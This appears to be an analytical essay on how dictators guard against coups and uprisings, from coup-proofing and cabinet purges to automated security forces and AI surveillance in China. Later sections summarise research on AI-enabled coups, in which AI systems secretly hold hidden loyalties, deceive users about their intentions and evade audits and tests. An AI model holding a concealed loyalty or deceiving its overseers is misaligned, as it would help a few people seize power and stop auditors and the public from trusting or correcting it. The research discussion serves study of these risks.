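Rulers are most at risk while they are creating a new force. Officers may resent it, and De Bruin finds that a coup attempt becomes more likely in the following year. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of her later book, reports that the risk rises after rulers create militias or intelligence services but doesn't change significantly after they create presidential guards or militarised police. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba set up paramilitary police and kept power. Soldiers overthrew Modibo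 Keïta, who had set up a militia in Mali, and Kwame Nkrumah, who had set up a presidential guard in Ghana. De Bruin acknowledges that she can't rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup.

Secret police are supposed to prevent coup attempts. Rulers often set up several agencies with overlapping duties, so that each watches the army and the others. The long-run effect of secret police on coups is hard to measure, because a plot they break up early may never appear in the data.

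Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from De Bruin. Using data from 1975 to 1999, they find that dividing the armed forces reduces coup attempts until there are about two equally strong organisations, and that further division increases them. They expected the same pattern in the success rate of attempts, but didn't find it.

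Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. According to Jin's summary, Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) alone reports two different results.

| Study | What it counts | Effect on attempts | Effect on their success |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruin | Security forces outside the army's command | No reduction, and an increase just after a new force is created | Lower |
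| Böhmelt and Pilster | Balance between rival military organisations | Fewest with about two equal forces | No clear effect |
| Powell, first measure | Number of effective ground forces | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Powell, second measure | Presence of paramilitary forces | Fewer | Lower |

De Bruin's data seem the best suited to the question, because they record who commands each force and where it is deployed. They suggest that rival forces mainly help a ruler defeat coups rather than deter them. Other researchers doubt that such counterbalancing does much to prevent coups. The economist Gutmann says his own research left him unimpressed with it. He and his co-authors, led by Gassebner, tested 66 proposed causes of coups in 164 countries between 1952 and 2011, and slow growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out.

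### Payments

Instead of weakening his officers, a ruler can spend money to try to keep them content. But a richer army is more able to stage a coup, even if it is less willing to, as Powell points out in the same 2012 article. Payments should therefore reduce the number of attempts but make the remaining ones more likely to succeed. In Sudduth's data, rulers with larger military budgets were less likely to lose power in a coup, after she adjusted for income per person and other factors. This suggests that the fall in attempts outweighs the higher chance that each one succeeds.

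The best way to prevent a coup may also depend on who is plotting it. Using data on the Middle East and North Africa, Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that senior officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different motives and opportunities, so a measure that stops one group may not stop the other. For example, a general can share in the defence budget in ways that a captain can't.

Civilian allies also want a share, and a parliament can give them one. Bove and Rivera find that elected legislatures lower the risk of a coup. Sudduth, in *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won't prevent your overthrow*, thinks scholars have overrated this protection, because more than 62% of coups between 1946 and 2010 changed the whole regime, and plotters who want that gain little from a seat in the old regime's parliament.

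### When loyalty starts to pay

Long rule itself may make insiders more loyal. *The Dictator's Inner Circle* (Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, 2014) uses records of cabinet ministers in 15 sub-Saharan African countries between 1960 and 2004. Leaders' yearly risk of losing office started at about 17% and had roughly halved by their tenth year. But ministers' risk of being dismissed by the same leader typically rose by about half between their first and fifth years, and in some countries then dropped sharply.

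Francois and colleagues explain this with a model in which ministers become more dangerous as they gain experience and contacts. Each year a minister gains a random amount of "coup capacity", and once his total reaches a threshold he can attempt a coup. The estimated average gain per year was 61% of the threshold in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 36% in Cameroon. The leader watches for ministers who reach the threshold and dismisses them before they can act.

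But a minister who could stage a coup may not want to. He stays loyal if

$$\gamma V_{\text{leader}} \le V_{\text{minister}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the chance that his coup would succeed, $V_{\text{leader}}$ is what he would gain by leading a new regime, and $V_{\text{minister}}$ is the value of keeping his post. New regimes are fragile. Under a new leader, a minister's post isn't secure anyway, so he gives up little by gambling on a coup. Under an established leader, he would be giving up a fairly safe post for a fragile regime of his own. At some point, which Francois and colleagues call the safe date, the gamble stops being worthwhile for good, and the leader no longer has to dismiss experienced ministers.

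Until then, a minister can't simply promise to wait. If he would eventually want to stage a coup, the leader will dismiss him at the first opportunity, so he would do better to strike first. The leader expects this and acts even earlier.

Other explanations fit the data less well. If leaders were only weeding out incompetent ministers, a minister's risk of dismissal should fall from the start of his tenure. If they were giving each politician a turn to enrich himself, the risk should keep rising the longer he stays.

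In this model, holding power makes it easier to keep because the longer a leader survives, the more his ministers can expect to gain from staying with him, and the less he has to fear from them. He doesn't have to take power from his allies to become safer, which is also true in Melnick and colleagues' model but not in Svolik's.

This could happen even if long-serving leaders are safer only because of selection. In the earlier example of weak and strong rulers, a ruler who had lasted ten years was nearly twice as likely as a new one to last another ten. A minister would therefore have good reason to stay loyal to him rather than try to set up his own regime. That loyalty would make the ruler safer still, so selection could itself cause some compounding.

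Francois and colleagues estimate that a leader's early fragility lasts 15 years. After that, they assume his risk of losing power stays at 5% a year. They also take the early fall in his risk as given, so their model can explain why ministers become loyal to a secure leader, but it doesn't measure how much their loyalty adds to his security.

For 13 of the 85 leaders, the estimates imply that their ministers never became safe, and for another 19 the data are too thin to tell. One of the 13 appears to be Gnassingbé Eyadéma, who ruled Togo for 38 years, so a leader can last a long time without this kind of loyalty. The estimates of $\gamma$ are also strangely low, at around 0.1% to 0.25%, when about half of real coup attempts succeed. Francois and colleagues explain that these figures also include the chance that a leader can claim a share of a ministry's output, but that chance would have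 to be below 1% to explain the difference.

When Francois and colleagues shortened the fragile period in their model from 15 years to 12, ministers' average time in office fell in all 15 countries. A shorter fragile period makes leadership more valuable, including to a minister who seizes it. A surveillance system that protected whoever controlled it would therefore weaken one of the main reasons for ministers to stay loyal, unless it worked only for the current ruler.

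### Weak armies and civil wars

Coup-proofing makes armies worse at fighting. Powell (2014), in *Regime vulnerability and the diversionary threat of force*, says this is because rival forces take resources from the regular army and divided forces find it harder to coordinate. Gaddafi banned his army from forming division-level commands, so its officers had to improvise them during the war with Chad in the 1980s. Libya had far more advanced weapons and still lost badly. Payments to personnel can do similar damage. In Zimbabwe an estimated 68% of military spending went on allowances, while most of the army's vehicles didn't work.

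More generally, *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (Pilster and Böhmelt, 2011) finds that more heavily coup-proofed armies suffered higher casualty rates than their opponents. Caitlin Talmadge's book *The Dictator's Army* traces poor battlefield performance to how rulers promote, train and command their soldiers. Her cases include Iraq, whose army fought poorly for much of its war with Iran but improved after Saddam Hussein loosened his controls over some units.

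A weak army also makes rebellion easier. Using data on 49 African states from 1970 to 2000, Powell estimated the yearly chance that a civil conflict with at least 25 battle deaths would begin. For an otherwise typical state, the chance was 1.1% with one effective ground force, 1.8% with two, 3.2% with three and 5.9% with four. Reverse causation may inflate these figures.

Even if we take the evidence at face value, a ruler might accept a higher risk of civil war in return for a lower risk of a coup. Suppose that having three forces instead of one cuts his yearly coup risk from 6% to 3%, and that one in four of the extra civil wars removes him. Those wars then add about half a percentage point to his yearly risk of losing power, so the substitution rate $s$ defined earlier is about 0.18. If his total risk was 10% a year, it falls to about 7.5%, and he can expect about 13 years in power instead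 of 10. His subjects, however, face almost three times the risk of civil war.

Rulers often make invasions and rebellions harder to defeat by keeping their best troops in the capital. Mobutu Sese Seko refused to send his well-trained presidential division to fight invaders in Zaire's Shaba province or the rebellion that overthrew him in 1997. Powell (2017) argues that coup-proofing is most likely to lead to civil war when a ruler fears a coup too much to let such units leave the capital. His dissertation, *Coups and Conflict* (2012), found that authoritarian leaders faced more insurgency when extensive coup-proofing coincided with a high risk of a coup.

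Rival forces can also turn a coup attempt into a war. They protect the ruler because they are willing to fight back, but their resistance also spreads the violence. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that escalated into civil war. Few coup attempts escalate this way, but she finds that they are more likely to when rival forces exist.

Purging an ethnic group from government adds the risk of civil war that Roessler describes. People who have recently held office have money, contacts and sometimes soldiers, so they can organise a rebellion more easily than a group that never had power. However, Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) point out that purging senior officers may deter unrest by showing that the ruler can identify and remove powerful opponents. That seems more likely to work when the purged officers have no large community supporting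 them.

### The collapse of Assad's army

The data used in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* include 12 coup attempts in Syria, eight of them successful. Hafez al-Assad took power in a coup in 1970, and after that no coup removed him or his son Bashar, who succeeded him in 2000. Both men gave most senior commands to fellow Alawites, members of a religious minority, and kept several intelligence agencies that watched the army and one another. Bashar's brother Maher commanded the elite Fourth Division.

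These methods probably helped Bashar survive the uprising that began in 2011. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted, but few large units changed sides, and his generals didn't overthrow him. The army couldn't defeat the rebels alone, however, so Bashar came to depend on Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and, from 2015, Russian air power.

On 27 November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. They took Aleppo within days and Hama on 5 December. Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers, but many units retreated or dispersed with little fighting. The rebels entered Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Russia.

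Coup-proofing can't fully explain Assad's fall, because much the same system had held out for 13 years. By late 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Syria's economy was in ruins, which left soldiers with very little pay. But coup-proofing helps explain why Assad needed so much foreign help. It had produced an army that was unlikely to overthrow him but unable to save him. Even the many Alawite officers who had reason to fear a rebel victory mostly didn't fight to the end.

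### Do the costs grow with time in power?

Purges and new forces are most dangerous to a ruler when he first introduces them. A ruler who has survived both can keep the benefits without running the same risks again, which helps rulers who have already been in power for some time.

Military weakness probably builds up more slowly. Each round of promotions for loyalty leaves fewer capable commanders, and the damage may stay hidden until a war. Stevens disarmed Sierra Leone's regular army and held power for 17 years before retiring peacefully. The regime he left behind suffered the consequences. Rebels invaded six years after he retired, and soldiers overthrew his successor the following year. Mobutu ruled for 32 years before his army's weakness led to his fall.

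These cases suggest, but don't establish, that protecting a ruler from coups damages the army more the longer he stays in power. Powell compares states with different numbers of armed forces, not the same army early and late in a ruler's career. The damage also isn't always permanent, since Iraq's army improved once Saddam relaxed his control over it.

The danger of a coup can also return. Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that coup-proofing ended runs of coups and gave rulers more time, but that a ruler's risk of falling to a coup stayed constant however long he had been in office. Attempts tended to come either just after a change of power or when a ruler had stayed so long that he was a lame duck.

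That late danger fits the logic of the African cabinet model, although the model's constant 5% risk does not account for ageing. Ministers stay loyal to an established leader because they expect him to keep them in office for years. Once he is old or ill, they lose that expectation, and a coup may be their best chance of keeping their positions under his successor.

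## Would automated security forces remove the need for loyal people?

Assad fell when his soldiers stopped fighting for him, and many other dictators have fallen because soldiers or police refused orders or changed sides. Machines that always obeyed would remove that danger, but a ruler might still depend on people, because somebody has to build, update and command the machines.

### What happens when soldiers refuse

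Dictators usually send the police against protesters first. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) identifies 40 crises between 1946 and 2014 in which the police couldn't contain a mostly peaceful movement and the dictator turned to the army. In each, the army either used large-scale violence against the protesters, shifted its loyalty (by staying in barracks or openly siding with the crowd), or staged a coup.

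| What the army did | Crises | Leader gone within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the protesters | 19 | 12 (63%) |
| Shifted its loyalty | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 (100%) |

Rulers usually lost power when their armies refused to attack, but they often lost it even when their armies obeyed. Of the 40 rulers, 31 lost power. If all 40 armies had obeyed, and their rulers had fallen at the same rate as those whose armies did attack, about 25 would have lost power. By this rough estimate, guaranteed obedience would have saved only about six rulers.

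The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* summarises research by Dworschak in which security forces decide whether to defect based on who they think will win. If soldiers mostly abandon rulers who are already losing, some of those rulers would have fallen anyway. But human armies also tend to split while repressing people, which a force of obedient machines wouldn't do. In Venezuela in 1958, parts of the armed forces attacked the crowds while others mutinied, and the dictator, Marcos Pérez Jiménez, fled.

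An automated security force would have done little for Władysław Gomułka, Poland's party leader. In 1970 the army and police crushed an uprising of shipyard workers, and his colleagues in the Politburo then pushed him out. Croissant and colleagues point out that rulers who fell despite a crackdown most often fell to pressure from inside their own coalition.

Stephan and Chenoweth report a much larger effect of defection in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008). They compare 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and count a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. Among nonviolent campaigns, defection multiplied the odds of success over failure by about 46. With defection, a campaign that was otherwise as likely to succeed as to fail would have had a 98% chance of success. Defection made no significant difference for violent campaigns.

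The figure of 46 is based on only 94 campaigns and probably overstates the effect of defections. Stephan and Chenoweth count defections up to the end of a campaign, when soldiers may have been joining the side that was already winning, and they say their design can't establish causation. Only 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns involved defections.

Soldiers can be disloyal without joining the other side. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, find that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and side-switching are more likely during violent campaigns. Shirking is hard for a ruler to prevent, because a policeman who ignores protesters or fires over their heads takes little risk, and his commander may never know. Obedient machines would not shirk, so automation would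 hurt peaceful movements in particular.

The closest existing comparison to automated security forces is human forces that are personally loyal to the dictator. Chin and colleagues estimate that a one standard deviation increase in a dictator's personal control of his security forces lowers the yearly chance of a mass uprising by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. This is a large effect, because uprisings begin in fewer than 4% of years under autocratic rule. But they find no such protection against rebellions or coups that change the regime, and their estimates suggest that personal control may make these more likely.

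### The unit that ran the army's paperwork

In September 2025 young people in Madagascar began protesting about water and power shortages. On 11 October an army unit called CAPSAT joined them. Its officers urged other units to refuse "orders to shoot" and announced that all army orders would now come from their headquarters, the German broadcaster DW reported in *Madagascar* (2025). President Andry Rajoelina reportedly left the country the next day. Parliament voted to impeach him, and Colonel Michael Randrianirina announced on 14 October that the army had taken power, according to Taha's *Madagascar protests* (2025). Randrianirina, the head of CAPSAT, then told reporters that he was taking the position of president, according to Semafor.

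CAPSAT manages the army's personnel, logistics and technical services and is not a front-line combat unit. Rajoelina knew the danger it posed, since it had supported the revolt that brought him to power in 2009, and he tried to place loyalists elsewhere in the armed forces. Rose Mumanya, a risk analyst, told DW that CAPSAT had still remained independent of him.

One case can't show how often support units decide who rules, and CAPSAT also had allies among the country's business elite. But an automated army would still need people to run its logistics and technical services, and it would have far fewer soldiers to use against them if they rebelled.

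### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. A ruler can build a strong army and risk a coup, or keep the army weak and risk losing to rebels or foreign enemies.

McMahon and Slantchev reduce the problem to a ruler and one general. The general has a chance $P_1$ of winning if he stages a coup, and a chance $P_T$ of defeating the outside threat, whether he is then serving the ruler or ruling himself. Both chances rise with the resources the ruler gives him. Ruling is worth 1 to him, his present position is worth $b$, and attempting a coup costs him $c$. He stays loyal if

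$$P_T\,(P_1 - b) \le c$$

Suppose that $b$ is 0.4, $c$ is 0.1, and the outside threat is twice as strong as the ruler's own guards. An army as strong as the guards would have a 50% chance of overthrowing the ruler, too low for the general to attempt a coup, but only a 33% chance of defeating the threat. If the ruler makes the army four times as strong, its chance of defeating the threat rises to 67%, but its chance of overthrowing him rises to 80%, and the general now prefers a coup.

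McMahon and Slantchev argue that a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can usually escape this trap by finding the right mix of rewards and restrictions. If his officers know more about the threat than he does, he may build an army that is too weak for the enemy, or strong enough to tempt its commander to seize power.

Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, describe how regimes founded by rebels have eased the dilemma. Rebel leaders have to delegate to their commanders to win the war, and after years of fighting together each side believes the other's promises. Such regimes are typically very durable because the ruler shares power with armed men, but an automated army would let a ruler avoid doing so.

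In the model, every general would rather rule than serve. That would not be true of a machine that reliably did what its ruler ordered, so he could make his army as strong as he liked without tempting it to seize power. But it may still be true of the people who control the machines. They would command an army far stronger than any general's, and would probably know much more than the ruler about what it could do and whom it would obey. The ruler could then face the same dilemma with them as he did with his generals.

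### Taking power with AI and keeping it

The idea that machines could keep a dictator in office is older than today's AI. In *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression*, Roff (2016) suggested that some leaders might stay in power through automated violence, depending on their regime type, resources, foreign aid and technology.

The most detailed recent argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. They expect such AI to make coups easier in three ways:

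- A leader could staff the army and the government with AI systems that were loyal only to him. Today even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and many people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders limits what a leader can do.
- AI systems could appear to serve an institution while secretly being loyal to someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built them.
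- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, which would give them a large advantage over everyone who might oppose them.

Davidson and his co-authors write mostly about how someone could take power, including in established democracies, and less about how they could keep it. They argue that a ruler who had taken power could replace even his closest allies with AI, that strikes and civil disobedience might stop working, and that AI systems could keep pursuing his goals far into the future.

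In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson says that a ruler who needs human helpers has to give them an ideology or justification they can support, so he can't grab power too openly. The rest of society can also refuse to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power amid widespread discontent. He thinks such a government might be able to replace the people who wouldn't cooperate if it had sufficiently powerful AI.

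Only the loyal workforce clearly helps someone already in power. Hidden loyalties threaten him unless they are to him. Exclusive access helps whoever has it, and that could be a security chief or a company executive. So the argument that AI makes coups easier is partly an argument that AI makes rulers less safe. It supports the idea of permanent rule only if the ruler can keep everyone else from using the same means against him, which would probably be hardest in the months after he took power.

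### A thousand officers or five administrators

A conventional coup is a coordination problem. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters succeed by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won, so a minority can defeat a majority that would rather keep the old ruler.

Officers plotting against a ruler first have to find one another without being caught. If each officer they approached had a 5% chance of informing the ruler, a plot that needed 50 officers would have only an 8% chance of staying secret. This need to coordinate has protected rulers from their armies. A ruler who replaced a thousand officers with five administrators of an automated force could lose that protection, because an administrator who could redirect the force alone wouldn't have to approach anyone.

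In return, he would have far fewer people to watch. He could vet five administrators thoroughly, pay them enormous sums and have each of them followed everywhere, which he could not do with a thousand officers. Five people willing to use force on a crowd are also much easier to find than fifty thousand.

The administrators of an automated force would be harder to monitor than military officers. Officers who plan a coup have to meet and move troops, and other soldiers understand what that means. An administrator's betrayal might look like routine maintenance to anyone but another expert, so the ruler would need experts to check on his administrators, and he would have to trust those experts too.

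Suppose each of the five has a 1% chance each year of turning on the ruler and succeeding. His yearly risk from the group is then 4.9%, not much below the 6% risk of a coup in the earlier example. If the people watching the five stopped four out of five of these betrayals, the risk would fall to about 1%. A ruler could therefore gain a lot from automation, but most of the gain would depend on the people keeping watch.

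He might also require several administrators to approve any important change. If there are $n$ administrators and $k$ must approve, then $k$ of them acting together can betray him, and $n-k+1$ acting together can block him. The two numbers always add up to

$$k + (n-k+1) = n+1$$

If an automated force has five administrators and any one of them can approve a change, a single traitor can take control. If all five must approve, any one of them can paralyse the force by refusing, which is the danger automation was supposed to remove. If three must approve, it takes three people to seize control or to paralyse the force. To make both betrayal and refusal require many people, the ruler has to share control among many people, as armies already do.

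A personal veto would help the ruler more, because nobody could change the machines without his consent if the veto worked as he believed. He would still have to trust whoever built the veto, and the force might stall if he were ill or out of reach.

### Checking that the machines are loyal

AI systems might eventually do the administrators' work as well. If the ruler could verify that all of these systems would obey him, he would no longer need the five people, and most of the sceptics' argument about automated forces would no longer apply.

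Forethought's researchers wrote in April 2025 that developers had already trained AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, but that the deception was basic and easy to discover. More advanced systems might hide a loyalty much better. Detection methods would improve too, and the researchers didn't claim to know whether hiding or detection would improve faster. They worried that auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were auditing, or too little access to its models and training data.

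AI has become far more capable since then, but in late 2026 nobody can prove what a large AI model will do in every situation. Testing gives limited assurance. If a system obeys in 3,000 simulated crises, its owner can be 95% confident that it would disobey in fewer than one in 1,000 crises of the same kind. But the tests provide little evidence of how it would act in a crisis unlike the simulated ones, and a hidden loyalty might appear only in such a crisis.

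Most rulers also couldn't interpret the tests themselves, so they would have to rely on human experts or on other AI systems that somebody had already checked. Several independent teams could check one another's work, much as dictators have had several intelligence agencies watch one another. That would make betrayal harder, but the ruler would still depend on people not to collude.

Even with perfect verification, the ruler would still have to decide whom the machines should obey. If they obeyed whoever held his office, a rival who won a palace intrigue would gain an army that could never refuse him. Ministers would have more reason to turn on the ruler, as they would with a surveillance system that protected whoever controlled it. If the machines instead obeyed only the ruler himself, nobody could command the army if he fell into a coma.

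### How many people automated forces still need

Armies have automated much more of combat than of repression. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues wrote in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that machine learning was already allowing weapons to replace soldiers in many battlefield roles. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) described rapid development and deployment of AI in weapons and command systems.

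An uncrewed weapon can still need many people. In 2011 the US Air Force needed about 170 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock, including pilots, mechanics and the analysts who studied its video. The small attack drones common in Ukraine need only a few people each, and software that flies many at once could reduce that number further. But people still make, repair, transport and supply these drones.

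Controlling a population also involves work that drones do badly, such as searching houses, making arrests, guarding prisons and staffing checkpoints for months. Robots would have to improve a lot before they could do all this. Cost may be less of an obstacle. Forethought's researchers cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could eventually fall below $1. A force of 100,000 robots working around the clock would cost about $16 billion a year at the higher price and under $1 billion at the lower one, which many governments could afford.

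As far as is publicly known, no government can yet put down a mass uprising or a mutiny without relying on people. Human forces carried out Iran's crackdown in January 2026. In August, young soldiers in Niger mutinied against the junta that had ruled since 2023 and fought for control of the capital's main airport and the area around the presidential palace. The Associated Press reported in *Inside 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) that the presidential guard and other loyal troops, with Russian help, defeated them within about a day. The mutineers seem to have been angry about jihadi attacks that killed many soldiers. Machines would have had no such grievance, but the junta survived because enough armed people were willing to fight for it.

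Partial automation could help a ruler long before he can do without people altogether. Suppose he can rely on only one soldier in ten to fire on a crowd. An army of 50,000 then contains 5,000 such soldiers, too few if he needs 20,000. If machines cut the number he needs to 4,000, he can use only reliable soldiers and leave the rest in barracks.

The other 45,000 would still have weapons and could see that they were becoming unnecessary. Coup attempts have been more common in the year after rulers created new forces to counterbalance the army. A force that threatened to replace the army altogether would give officers an even stronger reason to act before it was ready.

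## Does AI surveillance prevent uprisings?

A ruler who could stop uprisings before they began wouldn't need soldiers willing to fire on crowds, or machines to replace them. Uprisings are also a growing danger to autocrats. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports that coups ended about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only 9% of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. The share that fell to protests rose from 16% to 23%.

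### From watching people to staying in power

Surveillance can keep a ruler in power only if several conditions are met. Police must identify the people most likely to organise a revolt, and arrest or obstruct them in time. Other people must be too frightened to join in, or unable to coordinate. Surveillance must also prevent at least one protest that would have brought the ruler down.

China's Golden Shield Project, a police system that the central government began to fund in 2001, connects databases of residents to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. A local official told Xu (*To Repress or to Co-opt?*, 2020) that when someone blacklisted for petitioning the authorities books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

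Egypt's government reportedly installed software on dissidents' phones that let it read their files and email, track their movements and see whom they contacted. Frantz and colleagues report that the government used this information to identify the most threatening opponents, and that it arrested at least 33 opposition figures.

The evidence on deterrence is less clear. In Xu's experiments in China, both digital surveillance and human informers made people less willing to take part in politics, according to Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022). But Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that the effect on everyday obedience fades as people get used to surveillance and revise their estimates of the risk. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, argues that studies of protest in China disagree partly because they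 lump together different technologies, such as visible cameras, which make people restrain themselves or move out of view, and software that identifies people, which lets police intervene.

Governments can also disrupt coordination directly by blocking websites or shutting down the internet, but people who are offline are harder to watch. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of Anita Gohdes's book *Repression in the Digital Age*, surveillance helps security forces choose their targets, while shutdowns tend to accompany larger and more indiscriminate violence.

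A ruler does not need to have been in power for long to use AI surveillance. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had roughly one spy for every 66 citizens, and it took decades to recruit and train them. A government can now buy much of that capacity from abroad and train a small staff to use it. AI surveillance could therefore protect new dictators as much as long-serving ones.

### Arrests in place of welfare

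Xu starts from the problem that dictators don't know who their real enemies are. Some opponents are radicals who would organise a protest, and many more are moderates who might join one. A ruler who can't tell them apart could jail them all, but that is expensive and likely to provoke a backlash. Providing benefits for everyone, such as schools and clinics, is usually cheaper and keeps the moderates at home, so the radicals have nobody to lead. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, the ruler can jail them and spend less on everyone else.

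To test this, Xu compared Chinese counties that got the Golden Shield early with those that got it later. About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had completed the first phase by 2005. Public security spending then rose 11.6% more in their counties than elsewhere. A second method, which allows for the possibility that earlier spending was driving later spending, gives 3.6%. Xu regards these as upper and lower bounds on the effect.

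The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Each pilot county then had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than it otherwise would have. That is a large increase relative to the average of 0.13 for all counties, but it amounts to about 66 extra prisoners a year across the pilot counties. Welfare spending and several public goods also grew more slowly where surveillance was in place.

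The two groups of counties had followed similar trends before the cameras arrived, which makes it more likely that the cameras caused the difference. The evidence on spending is weaker, because Xu identified the early prefectures from a list of police bureaus that the ministry had commended for excellent work, and well-run bureaus may have received more money anyway. Some of the extra spending may also have paid for running the new system.

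By 2017, pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide. The first explanation would be good for a ruler and the second bad, but the data aren't enough to tell which is right.

Xu measures repression rather than protest, so the study can't show that the arrests prevented any protests. It does suggest that if the ruler lets welfare fall behind, moderates may have less reason to stay at home, and he may depend more on catching every radical.

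### Facial recognition and local unrest

The best evidence that AI reduces unrest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper combines news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI. Police bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the three months after unrest. They later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits did desk work.

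Because troubled places buy more AI, a simple comparison could make AI look as if it caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues get around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which no police force can choose. From 18 weather measurements, and from whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day, they predicted how much unrest each prefecture would have. They then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, their model is

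$$\text{Unrest} = \beta_1 A + \beta_2 W + \beta_3 (A \times W) + \dots$$

where $A$ is the stock of police AI and $W$ is how favourable the weather is to unrest. They estimate $\beta_2$ at about 0.92 and $\beta_3$ at about −0.23. One standard deviation more AI therefore cuts the effect of the weather from 0.92 to 0.69, or by a quarter. If favourable weather would normally lead to 20 extra episodes of unrest, it would lead to about 15 in a place with that much more AI.

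When police had bought cameras as well as AI, the effect of the weather on unrest fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no difference, which fits the argument that identifying people matters more than visibly watching them. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't reduce unrest either, so the result probably isn't just a sign that better-run or more modern places have less unrest.

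The study shows that AI weakens one trigger of unrest, but it doesn't show that AI reduces unrest overall. In average weather, prefectures with more police AI had almost the same amount of unrest as others, and those with more of both AI and cameras had somewhat more. That may only be because places with more unrest buy more equipment, which is the problem the study used weather to try to solve.

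The study also covers small, local unrest, and Beraja and colleagues left out the few events at the national level. About a quarter of the episodes were protests and the rest were demands and threats, though the results were similar for each kind. People whose decision to protest depends on the weather probably aren't the ones who would risk their lives in a revolution. Beraja and colleagues caution that AI isn't yet the main source of China's political stability.

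Their other finding better supports the idea that power compounds. Firms that won police contracts after local unrest produced about 49% more software within two years, including products for commercial customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Unrest leads the government to buy AI, and those purchases lead to better AI, which may make the next round of unrest easier to suppress. However, the exports also give other governments, including ones that have only just taken power, the benefit of China's experience.

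### Fewer protests or longer rule?

Frantz and colleagues examined both protests and regime survival, using an index of digital repression based on experts' ratings of how much each government monitored, censored and shut down social media and the internet. When a dictatorship's score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, its chance of at least one protest the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58%. The number of protests also fell.

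Regimes that used more digital repression were also less likely to collapse. Regimes that scored one unit higher on the digital repression index had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, compared with an average risk of 3.7%. But this result was not statistically significant in two other standard models. And when Frantz and colleagues compared each regime with itself over time, its risk of collapse barely changed when digital repression increased. Strong regimes may simply be better able to use digital repression.

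The same three political scientists, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, go further in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, an essay for a wider audience, and write that digital autocracies have become "far more durable" than earlier ones. They note that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years before 2000 and nearly 25 since, and that the regimes that survived from 2000 to 2017 used more digital repression than those that fell. The first comparison may overstate technology's effect, since Djuve and colleagues find that regimes of all kinds, including democracies, collapsed less often between 1995 and 2016 than in the decades before. The second has the same problem as the comparison between regimes in Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright's paper.

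Digital repression could still be useful to a ruler, despite the lack of any clear effect on survival. Regimes fell at a rate of about 3.8% a year, and protests brought down about 23% of those that fell, so the yearly risk from protests was about 0.9 percentage points. A fall of 4 to 6 points from 58% is a reduction of 7% to 10%. If dangerous protests became rarer by the same proportion, the yearly risk of collapse would drop by less than 0.1 points. Counting every regime that fell through an election as brought down by protest would raise that drop to at most about 0.25 points. The data include only 41 collapses, too few to reliably detect such a small change. A change of this size would add between five months and two years to an average regime's life of 26 years.

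This calculation assumes that surveillance prevents dangerous protests as often as harmless ones. If $n$ is the number of protests in a year and $p$ is the chance that any one of them grows into an uprising that removes the ruler, then his yearly risk is roughly

$$h_{\text{uprising}} = n \times p$$

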